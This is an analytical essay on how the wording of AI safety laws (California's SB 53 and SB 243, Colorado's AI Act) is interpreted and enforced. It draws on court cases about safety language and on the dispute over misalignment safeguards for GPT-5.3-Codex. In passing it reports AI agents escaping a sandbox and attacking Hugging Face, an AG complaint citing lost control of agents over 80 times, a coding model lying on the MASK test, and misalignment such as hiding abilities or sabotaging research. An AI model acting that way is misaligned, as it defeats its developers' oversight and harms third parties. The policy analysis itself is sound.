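The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this process in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), an article on American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, explains that the Act didn't clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out what the ban required and how to measure compliance.

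In Edelman's account, employers responded by creating visible structures, such as equal opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. These showed respect for the law while leaving managers largely free to hire and promote as before. Personnel managers and lawyers spread the structures from one employer to the next until people expected any respectable organisation to have them. Judges and regulators also needed a way to recognise compliance, and began to accept the structures as evidence of it. Edelman thought this was most likely when a law was vague, regulated procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced.

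The 1992 article used a national survey of 346 organisations to trace when they created such offices and rules. The survey shows that these structures spread, but not that they were empty or that courts accepted them. In 2011, Edelman and four colleagues analysed 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of such structures, without asking whether they worked. Some of the structures did work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied 708 private workplaces and found that diversity training did little to increase the number of women and Black people in management, while making particular people responsible for diversity did more.

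California's SB 53 closely fits Edelman's three conditions. It leaves the content of a safety framework mostly to the developer, regulates whether the developer publishes and follows it, and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* puts OpenAI's valuation in early 2026 at about $730 billion, which is 730,000 times that cap.

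The theory only partly applies to AI, however. Employers built their structures in response to the Civil Rights Act, whereas leading AI companies had safety frameworks before SB 53 and had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to follow them. The legislature then made the framework itself a legal duty, so companies don't need to persuade a judge to accept it as a sign of compliance. Edelman could also study hundreds of employers over decades, while SB 53 is less than a year old and there are only a few frontier developers to study. And outsiders can sometimes compare the technical promises in a framework with the company's published test results, which is how the first public dispute under SB 53 began.

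### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, rated it "High" for cybersecurity, a level OpenAI had not assigned to any earlier release. A model at that level removes bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but couldn't rule it out.

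The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. The group said that the "High" rating required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research.

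OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said its tests had not shown that kind of autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

The disputed text is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists capabilities, the risks they create and the required safeguards in adjoining columns of a table. Several other passages also bear on the dispute:

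| Passage | Content | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | Requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", without mentioning autonomy | Midas Project's |
| Risks of High cyber capability, in the next column | Describes how a model that also has long-range autonomy could bypass OpenAI's controls | OpenAI's |
| Separate entry on long-range autonomy | Gives a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" if a model is High in any category | OpenAI's, slightly |
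| Method for choosing safeguards | Staff first identify plausible ways the risk could arise in the planned deployment | OpenAI's |
| Claims that can support misalignment safeguards | Include "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | Midas Project's, mostly |

The wording is ambiguous in the strict sense, because a condition in one column may or may not limit the requirement in the next. The Blackburn-Cruz burden test raised a similar problem. OpenAI can also ask why the framework has a separate entry on autonomy if High cyber capability is enough by itself to require misalignment safeguards. But on the Midas Project's reading, that entry still covers models rated High for biology, for which the table requires no such safeguards.

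The last row is the most awkward for OpenAI. It makes autonomy relevant, as OpenAI said it was, but on that reading the company must still write a safeguards report, where it can use evidence that a model lacks autonomy to show that its protections are sufficient. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which didn't check activity in real time, would not have been adequate for such a report.

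The Midas Project's reading predates the dispute. Ten months earlier, Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) had summarised the clause as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him and objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition openly. Instead, it explained its reading in the system card on the day of the release.

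OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process. Substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. The published evidence is mixed. The security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in one test of planning multi-stage attacks. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it produce new results after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI's own report on its simulated attacks mentions "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI also admitted it had no robust test for this ability.

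OpenAI applied safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule out High cyber capability, but it did not apply the misalignment safeguards, because it had not confirmed autonomy. A company that judges its own compliance has an incentive to resolve doubts like the one about autonomy in its own favour. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

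On balance, the Midas Project has the better reading of the clause, but OpenAI has a respectable argument based on the clause's purpose, since a model that can't act alone for long is less able to escape or sabotage anything. That argument may help OpenAI more against a charge of making misleading statements about its compliance than against a charge of failing to follow its framework, because SB 53 excuses such statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith but has no matching excuse for failing to follow a framework.

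### A new framework and a lawsuit

OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. It doesn't seem to have published a reworded version by late July, when the passages Nolan (2026) quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* still matched the 2025 text. On 28 May, however, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its framework under SB 53. This document doesn't contain the disputed clause. Its second tier of cyber risk repeats much of the old definition of "High", but it commits OpenAI only to "appropriate" mitigations that reduce risk to "acceptable levels".

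The change mattered within two months. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet the autonomy condition OpenAI had relied on in February. If so, the misalignment safeguards were required even on OpenAI's reading. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where they were. But by then the clause was in a document that OpenAI no longer named as its legal framework, and Nolan describes it as a voluntary commitment. A lawyer for the state could point out that OpenAI says in the new framework that the two documents together set out its practices, but that is a weaker basis for a penalty than a promise in the legal framework itself.

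Anthropic had separated its compliance framework from its voluntary policy earlier, just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the framework significantly thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. Keeping the two separate is defensible, because companies would publish fewer ambitious goals if each one carried a possible penalty, and a voluntary policy lets them keep aiming higher than the law requires. But nothing holds them to the voluntary policy, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

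Even when a company commits to a numerical limit, it can claim an exception after exceeding it. In its framework, xAI ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

In September the Midas Project made another accusation, this time under OpenAI's new framework. OpenAI had not published risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. The framework gives OpenAI some discretion, because it commits the company to using the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and to publishing only "details" of its assessments.

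The omission matters little for cyber risk, because OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, which defines that level in nearly the same words as the new framework's third tier. But the older framework has no rating for loss of control, so readers could not work out the model's tier for that risk. The Midas Project's case is strongest on loss of control, especially since SB 53 itself requires large developers to summarise the results of catastrophic-risk assessments done under their frameworks.

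California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February his office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that his office opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, after the Hugging Face attack, and then served a subpoena. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

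The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still become part of the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

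In Edelman's theory, visible structures protect a company because judges take them as evidence of compliance. Bonta is using OpenAI's published assurances as evidence against the company. If he succeeds, companies may take more care to keep their promises, or may promise less.

### "Reasonable measures" for companion chatbots

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, applies to far more companies than SB 53 and gives them no framework of their own to follow. Since January 2026, an operator has had to take "reasonable measures" to prevent its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a user it knows is a minor, or from telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The act doesn't set a failure rate for filters or list acceptable methods. Because the duty depends on knowing that a user is a minor, each company also has to decide how thoroughly to check ages, and a company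 that never checks will know of fewer minors.

Curl's argument about industry practice applies most strongly to a duty this open-ended. Suppose ten companies use filters that stop 95% of explicit replies to minors. A filter that stops 99% would cost each company $2 million a year and prevent $5 million of harm to its users. If a court asks only whether a company did what its competitors did, all ten can keep the cheaper filter and win their cases. No company then has a legal reason to be the first to buy the better filter, even though it would prevent more harm than it costs.

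Common practice can also get worse. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Those promises concern catastrophic risk, but companion chatbot companies could also lower their standards together, and a court that looked only at current practice would then hold them to a lower standard.

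A court's judgment of a company would depend heavily on which other companies it treated as the industry. The maker of a small companion app may look careful compared with makers of other small apps, but careless compared with a general chatbot company that employs a large safety team.

### Reasons to do more than competitors

Under American negligence law, a company can be negligent even if it follows industry practice. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners didn't supply them. Judge Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that following common practice was no defence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A judge who followed Hand would ask each of the ten chatbot companies why it had refused to spend $2 million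 to prevent $5 million of harm.

That threat is weaker for chatbots than it was for tugs. Radio receivers were cheap and everyone knew what they did, whereas companies rarely publish how often their filters fail. An injured family would need an expert to prove that a better filter was available at a reasonable price. Courts also give custom much more weight in medicine, where a doctor who follows accepted practice is usually safe from a malpractice claim. Curl's prediction is more likely to hold if judges treat AI safety as a specialist profession like medicine than if they treat a filter as ordinary safety equipment.

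Liability has already pushed some companies to do more than the statute requires. SB 243 lets an injured person sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and companies also face claims under older laws. In September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 243, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by steps OpenAI had taken after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Two months later Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that several families had sued, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations, a step that "reasonable measures" hardly requires.

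The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but press coverage and pressure from regulators may have too, and the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. State governments are adding to the legal risk. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging that they had ignored safety warnings and put children at great risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). However, lawsuits tend to follow severe and visible injuries, so they give companies less reason to fix a filter that often fails in less noticeable ways.

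Reputation gives companies only a limited incentive to make AI safer. It can matter a great deal after a public failure. Fortune (2026) suggests that OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53, made a month after the Hugging Face attack became public, could help the company show regulators and investors that it supports safe AI. But parents can't compare the failure rates of companion chatbots before their children use them, and some adult customers prefer a product with fewer restrictions.

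A large company may also want to raise the common standard because its competitors would have to meet it. Suppose one of the ten companies already owns the better filter and can run it for $200,000 a year. If it adopts the filter and most of the others follow, any company still using the old one will look unreasonable, and each competitor will face a $2 million bill. Curl's argument explains why a company would hesitate to exceed industry practice when doing so is expensive for everyone, but a company that can do it cheaply has a reason to go first, because its competitors will be judged against their peers.

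## How do courts read safety language?

Judges who interpret AI safety laws will find few rulings about AI, but American courts have spent decades deciding what "safe", "unreasonable risk" and "adequate margin of safety" mean in laws on workplaces, toxic substances and air pollution. Although the statutes use similar wording, courts overturned protective rules in two of the leading cases, and in another the Supreme Court stopped industry from weakening such rules.

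### Benzene and "significant risk"

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, a case summary in Environmental Law Reporter, calls the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best". OSHA relied instead on a general policy for substances that cause cancer, under which it assumed that no exposure was safe and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

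In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a new limit on workplace exposure to benzene set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Congress had authorised standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Five of the nine justices voted to strike down the limit, and four of them relied on the word "safe". Justice Stevens wrote for these four, who were a plurality but not a majority of the Court. He said that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. He held that a workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with "a significant risk of harm", and that OSHA had to find such a risk before it could lower the limit.

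Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol fumes is. These risks differ by a factor of a million, so the plurality had replaced one vague term with another. But under the new term, OSHA had to estimate the risk before acting, which its cancer policy had not required.

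Justice Marshall, dissenting with three others, accused the plurality of ignoring the act's plain meaning. Another section required OSHA to protect every employee from material harm "to the extent feasible" and did not mention significant risk. Marshall also objected that workers would bear the risk when the science was uncertain. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with numerical risk estimates. The Court's reading of "safe" delayed the limit by about nine years but did not change it.

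Requiring numbers could delay AI rules even longer. Researchers could study leukaemia among benzene workers, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) raised a similar concern about regulating the effects of climate change. The plurality did not require scientific certainty, however, and it allowed agencies to make cautious assumptions.

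It also suggested that OSHA could use monitoring and medical tests to check whether its limits were right. In 1987 a federal appeals court let OSHA require medical checks in cottonseed mills without first proving a significant risk there. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, experts had unanimously recommended the checks, partly to gather evidence for assessing the risk. By analogy, an agency could probably defend a duty to report AI incidents on weaker evidence than it would need to defend a ban on releasing a model.

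### Asbestos and the "least burdensome" rule

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk". The agency had to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that gave adequate protection. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned nearly all products containing asbestos. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban.

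The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. They objected mainly that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not worked out the costs and benefits of milder measures, such as warning labels. They also took "unreasonable" to mean that the agency had to weigh lives against money. The EPA estimated that banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would save about seven lives over 13 years, which the court said was probably fewer than swallowed toothpicks would kill in that time. The EPA put the cost of these bans at $200 million to $300 million.

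The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that section for the next 25 years. A rule that requires the least burdensome measure makes an agency's decisions easy to challenge, because opponents need only name a milder option whose costs the agency hasn't properly assessed. If an AI law included such a rule, a developer could challenge a ban on releasing a model by proposing a waiting list, a usage cap or closer monitoring.

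Congress rewrote the section in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" test and required the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, though cost still matters when the agency chooses a restriction. In 2024, eight years after the new wording removed a legal obstacle, the EPA restricted several dangerous solvents and banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported. By then, fear of lawsuits had driven most asbestos products off the American market.

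### Air pollution and the "adequate margin of safety"

The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set limits on common pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". When the agency tightened its limits on ozone and soot in 1997, industry groups argued that it should have considered the cost. They pointed out that a very expensive rule can also harm health, for example by closing factories and putting people out of work.

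All nine justices rejected this argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Scalia wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". He reasoned that Congress had expressly mentioned cost in other parts of the act, so it was unlikely to have left such an important factor implicit in words like "adequate" and "requisite".

| Case | Wording | Court's reading | Result |
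|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene, 1980 | "safe or healthful employment" | The agency must first find a significant risk | New limit struck down |
| Asbestos, 1991 | "unreasonable risk", "least burdensome" | The agency must weigh costs and examine milder measures | Most of the ban struck down |
| *Whitman*, 2001 | "adequate margin of safety" | The agency may not consider cost | Limits survived the challenge over cost |

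Much of the difference comes from the surrounding words. The asbestos statute required the EPA to consider burdens, while the air pollution section mentioned only health. The terms also had different functions. In the benzene case, "safe" determined whether OSHA could act at all, so requiring stronger evidence meant less protection. In *Whitman*, Congress had already ordered the EPA to act, and the "margin of safety" determined how much protection it had to provide.

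Wording alone can't explain these rulings, because the justices in the benzene case disagreed sharply about the same text. In 2015 the Court divided 5–4 over a law that let the EPA regulate power plants' toxic emissions if this was "appropriate and necessary". The majority held that "appropriate" required the agency to consider cost, because nobody would call it appropriate to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars of benefit. In *Whitman*, by contrast, the Court had read "adequate" to exclude cost.

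In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court also interpreted the word "feasible", which is close to the "technically feasible" in California's ban on stripping provenance data. It took the word to mean "capable of being done" and held that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits, though the agency still had to consider whether the industry as a whole could afford the rule. The ruling doesn't bind a California judge interpreting the state's ban, but it gives some support to the view that a platform can't avoid the ban just because preserving the data is expensive.

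### Who decides after *Loper Bright*

Since the 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to a federal agency's interpretation of an unclear statute and must find the best interpretation themselves. They may give the agency's view some weight if it is careful, consistent and well reasoned.

The Court also recognised that Congress sometimes gives the choice to an agency. Congress may tell the agency to define a particular term or to "fill up the details" of a scheme, or let it regulate within a flexible limit, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides how far the agency's discretion extends and whether the agency used it rationally.

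Suppose Congress passes this clause: "The developer of a frontier model shall maintain reasonable safeguards against serious misuse." A new AI Safety Office enforces it and says reasonable safeguards include 20 days of testing by outsiders before each release. A developer that tested its model for five days, using only its own staff, sues the Office.

In one version, the act adds that the Office "shall define 'reasonable safeguards' by regulation", and the Office does so. The judge would take three steps:

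1. She decides for herself what the delegated term could cover. The developer might argue that a test isn't a "safeguard", because it finds weaknesses without stopping anyone from exploiting them. She would probably reject this, since a developer can hardly build safeguards without finding the weaknesses.
2. She checks the Office's reasoning. It must explain why it chose 20 days, deal with serious objections about cost and rely on evidence.
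3. If the Office has done this, she upholds the 20 days, even if she would have chosen ten.

In the other version, the act doesn't specify who defines the term, and the Office has published only guidance. The judge must work out what "reasonable safeguards" means from the statute and perhaps from the law of negligence. She follows the guidance only as far as its arguments persuade her. If she concludes that ten days of outside testing would have been enough, this developer has broken the law, but there is no general 20-day rule. Another judge might reach a different conclusion about another model.

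The word "reasonable" doesn't give the Office discretion in the second version, because it describes how developers must behave, whereas the flexible words discussed in *Loper Bright* limit what an agency may do. If Congress had written "The Office may require reasonable safeguards", the Office would have had a good claim to discretion even without an instruction to define the term. The two clauses look almost the same to a non-lawyer, but the choice between them determines whether a court or the Office decides what is reasonable.

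The Constitution also limits delegation by requiring Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Justice Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote in the benzene case, thought Congress's instructions to OSHA failed this test. But the Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935, and in *Whitman* it held that "requisite to protect the public health" was clear enough. An instruction to define "reasonable safeguards against serious misuse" would probably pass too.

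### Major questions

Courts can rule against an agency that reads its delegated power too broadly. Under the **major questions doctrine**, the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the agency had power to set emission limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held that this power did not extend to pushing electricity companies from coal towards gas and renewable energy. Stevens had reasoned similarly in the benzene case, refusing to assume that Congress had given OSHA "unprecedented power over American industry" without a clear mandate.

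The imaginary Office could probably require 20 days of testing without raising a major question. It would be much more open to legal challenge if it defined "reasonable safeguards" to mean that nobody may release a more capable model for two years. The doctrine limits what agencies can do with vague language, but its own test is also vague. The Court has never set a figure for how much money or controversy makes a question major, so it is uncertain where the limit falls between these two rules.

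If Anthropic had fought the Commerce Department's export order on Fable 5, a widely used product, in court, it might have raised the major questions doctrine. Officials could have replied that Congress gives presidents wide powers over national security. But in February 2026, the Supreme Court held that a president's emergency power to "regulate" imports did not include imposing tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine and the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so how the doctrine applies to security measures remains unsettled.

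### State courts have their own rules

*Loper Bright* interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so it does not bind state courts reading state laws. Its effect in California is also limited because the state's Supreme Court had already told judges to treat two kinds of agency text differently in *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). If the legislature has delegated power to make a regulation, the court asks whether the agency stayed within that power and whether the regulation is reasonably necessary to carry out the statute. If an agency only gives its view of what the statute means, judges decide for themselves and give the view as much weight as it deserves.

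California judges would defer more to the state privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions than to guidance from an agency with no power to define a law's terms. If the Office of Emergency Services published its view of "materially increased catastrophic risk" in SB 53, a judge would treat it as advice, because the legislature gave the Office no power to define the phrase. California judges also readily use committee reports to work out the purpose of unclear wording. This makes their approach somewhat closer than that of many federal judges to the approach of EU courts, which interpret laws in light of their purpose.

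Other states differ in how much their courts defer to agencies' interpretations. Florida's constitution has forbidden such deference since 2018. New York courts defer more when a question depends on an agency's practical expertise than when it is purely about the meaning of words, so both sides could find support in a dispute over New York City's definition of "substantially assist". Colorado's Supreme Court held in 2021 that judges should consider an agency's interpretation but are not bound by it. California's Supreme Court has not adopted an equivalent of the major questions doctrine, which limits federal agencies.

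### When a law is too vague to enforce

A company can also argue that a statute is too vague to enforce. Under constitutional due process, a law is **void for vagueness** if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it has so few standards that officials can enforce it however they like. Courts apply this test most strictly to criminal laws and laws that restrict speech. They are more lenient about business regulation, because companies can get legal advice and can often ask an agency what a rule means.

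Courts don't usually find words about risk unconstitutionally vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court did strike down a sentencing provision about crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury", but it objected to making judges apply the phrase to an imagined typical version of a crime instead of what the defendant had done. The Court added that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a term like "substantial risk" to real conduct. Most AI safety duties concern an actual model and the precautions its developer took, so they should usually avoid this objection.

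xAI, the developer of the Grok models, nevertheless made vagueness one of six claims against Colorado's AI Act in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April. The act, which was due to take effect on 30 June, centred on the duty of "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued that "reasonable care" was undefined and asked how many consumer complaints would amount to a "credible report" of discrimination. It also objected that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, could write the rules, decide who had broken them and seek $20,000 per violation.

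xAI's attack on "reasonable care" looks weak, because if that phrase were too vague, much of American accident law would be too. xAI also confused vagueness with breadth. It complained that the definition of a "substantial factor" in a decision covered virtually all uses of AI, but if that is true, a company can easily tell that the law applies to it. xAI's objection to an exemption for efforts to "redress historical discrimination" was stronger, because the act did not specify which history counted or how far back a company could look.

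The Denver radio station KYGO reported that the act's supporters said it would help people understand when AI was used in important decisions about them, and that Weiser's office declined to comment on the suit. Colorado has not filed a defence on the merits, but it had good answers. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, which tied it to existing discrimination law. Developers that followed its documentation rules would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. The rulemaking power that xAI called a threat could also have clarified the terms before anyone faced a penalty.

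A judge might still have applied the stricter test for speech, since xAI claimed that the act would force it to change what Grok tells people. Weiser's description of the bill as "really problematic" in 2025 would also have been awkward, though an official can think a law unwise without thinking it unconstitutional.

### The Justice Department and the pause

The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It was the first time the Justice Department had intervened in a case against state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The judge allowed the intervention the same day, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government a right to join equal-protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important.

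The Justice Department's complaint was about equal treatment, not vagueness. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes its two arguments. The first was that the act compelled discrimination, because developers liable for unequal results would have to adjust their models by race or sex. The second was that the act's exemption for increasing diversity permitted discrimination. The intervention put more pressure on Colorado but did not strengthen the argument that the act was unclear.

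On 27 April a magistrate judge paused the case at the parties' request, without ruling on any constitutional claim. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars Weiser from starting enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for an injunction. It also covers any replacement act passed in the same legislative session.

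Lawyers have read even this short order in different ways. Cooper and colleagues describe it as protecting xAI, while Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) describes it as barring enforcement of any alleged violations. The text does not limit the order to xAI, which favours the second reading, but a court might be reluctant to protect every company in Colorado just because one sued.

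The deadline for xAI's request is ambiguous too. The company has 28 days to file after the state adopts "rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace" it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes the deadline as 28 days after either new regulations or new legislation. On that reading, the deadline passed in June. The wording more naturally means that the 28 days start only when the state adopts regulations, under whichever law is then in force. The docket showed no request by mid-November.

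### What became of Colorado's act

The act never took effect. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and concentrates on notices, documentation and people's rights to correct data and seek human review. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new law removes many of the provisions xAI challenged and may make some or all of the company's claims moot.

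The suit probably added urgency, but it can't be the whole reason for the repeal. Before xAI sued, Polis had signed the 2024 act with reservations, the legislature had delayed it, and a working group he convened had published a replacement framework. No judge ruled on whether the act was too vague, so critics of vague AI laws can't cite the case as a victory in court.

The replacement law also has an unclear term. It applies to automated technology used to "materially influence" an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them or give them a loan. This means the technology's output must affect the outcome and be more than a "de minimis" (trivial) factor. This time the legislature expressly let the attorney general clarify the term through "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators".

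The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests in August for whether a factor is de minimis. Under the first, its impact must be "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it must only be less than "substantial", and it might not count as substantial if other factors played a "significantly larger role". Suppose an employer gives a software score 20% of the weight in a hiring decision and an interview 80%. The law would cover the score under the first test but might not under the second. Even under the second, it would probably cover a score worth 49% beside an interview worth 51%, which New York City's rule leaves out.

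The department chose the second test in its October draft, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. A critic could argue that a factor worth a fifth of a decision is not trivial in ordinary English, so the draft narrows the statute instead of clarifying it. The attorney general would point to the express delegation. The critic seems to have the better argument, because a power to clarify how a term applies doesn't obviously include a power to change its meaning. Colorado judges would decide that question for themselves.

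Crenshaw supports the second test but has the opposite objection to the draft, that it covers too many decisions. The draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the person deciding saw its output and the outcome matched it. Say a recruiter sees scores for 100 applicants and agrees with the software on 90 of them. The presumption would apply to all 90, even if she would have made the same choices without the scores. Crenshaw calls this confusing correlation with causation. The criticism is fair, though the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed other substantial information. Employers hold that evidence and rejected applicants don't, which is a good reason to make employers produce it.

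The attorney general must adopt final rules before the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If xAI's 28 days run from that adoption, it will have to decide by late January at the latest whether to challenge the new wording. Until the court rules, the April order may prevent the state from enforcing the law. The department has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise doesn't bind anyone, and Weiser, who made it, is about to leave office. In November voters elected Jena Griswold to succeed him, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*, so she will inherit his rules, his enforcement policy and xAI's lawsuit.

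## Does more precise wording make an AI safety law work better?

Colorado's legislature dropped "reasonable care" from its AI law, and lawyers soon began arguing about "materially influence" instead. California's SB 53 is more precise than either version of Colorado's law, but its wording probably excluded the attack on Hugging Face. Precise wording prevents some failures and causes others, so drafters have to judge which are more likely for each clause.

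### The case for precise terms

If a law's terms are precise, companies know what it requires and can comply before anyone gets hurt. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that a law on frontier models that didn't define them would have an "unacceptably uncertain" scope. Some companies would do too much out of caution, and others would do too little by mistake and face punishment. But a precise definition also shows companies how to stay just outside the law. A developer that plans a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations knows in advance that the resulting model won't count as a frontier model under SB 53.

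Precise terms are also easier to enforce. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer compared a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with an instruction to "drive safely". A police officer can prove a driver's speed with a radar gun, whereas proving unsafe driving takes witnesses and argument. But under the speed limit, the officer may fine a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road and ignore a reckless one doing 50 in fog. A numerical limit also only helps if the enforcer can measure what it limits. Curl points out that Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much computation it used to train its open-weight Qwen models, so regulators may not know whether the models exceed California's threshold.

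A third argument is that opponents and officials can use a law's vague words against its purpose, as critics feared with "undue burden" in the Blackburn-Cruz text. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from LawAI, cites the main US anti-hacking statute, which bans computer access that exceeds what is "authorized". Prosecutors charged people who had merely broken a website's terms of service or an employer's rules on personal use, and courts only later narrowed the word's meaning.

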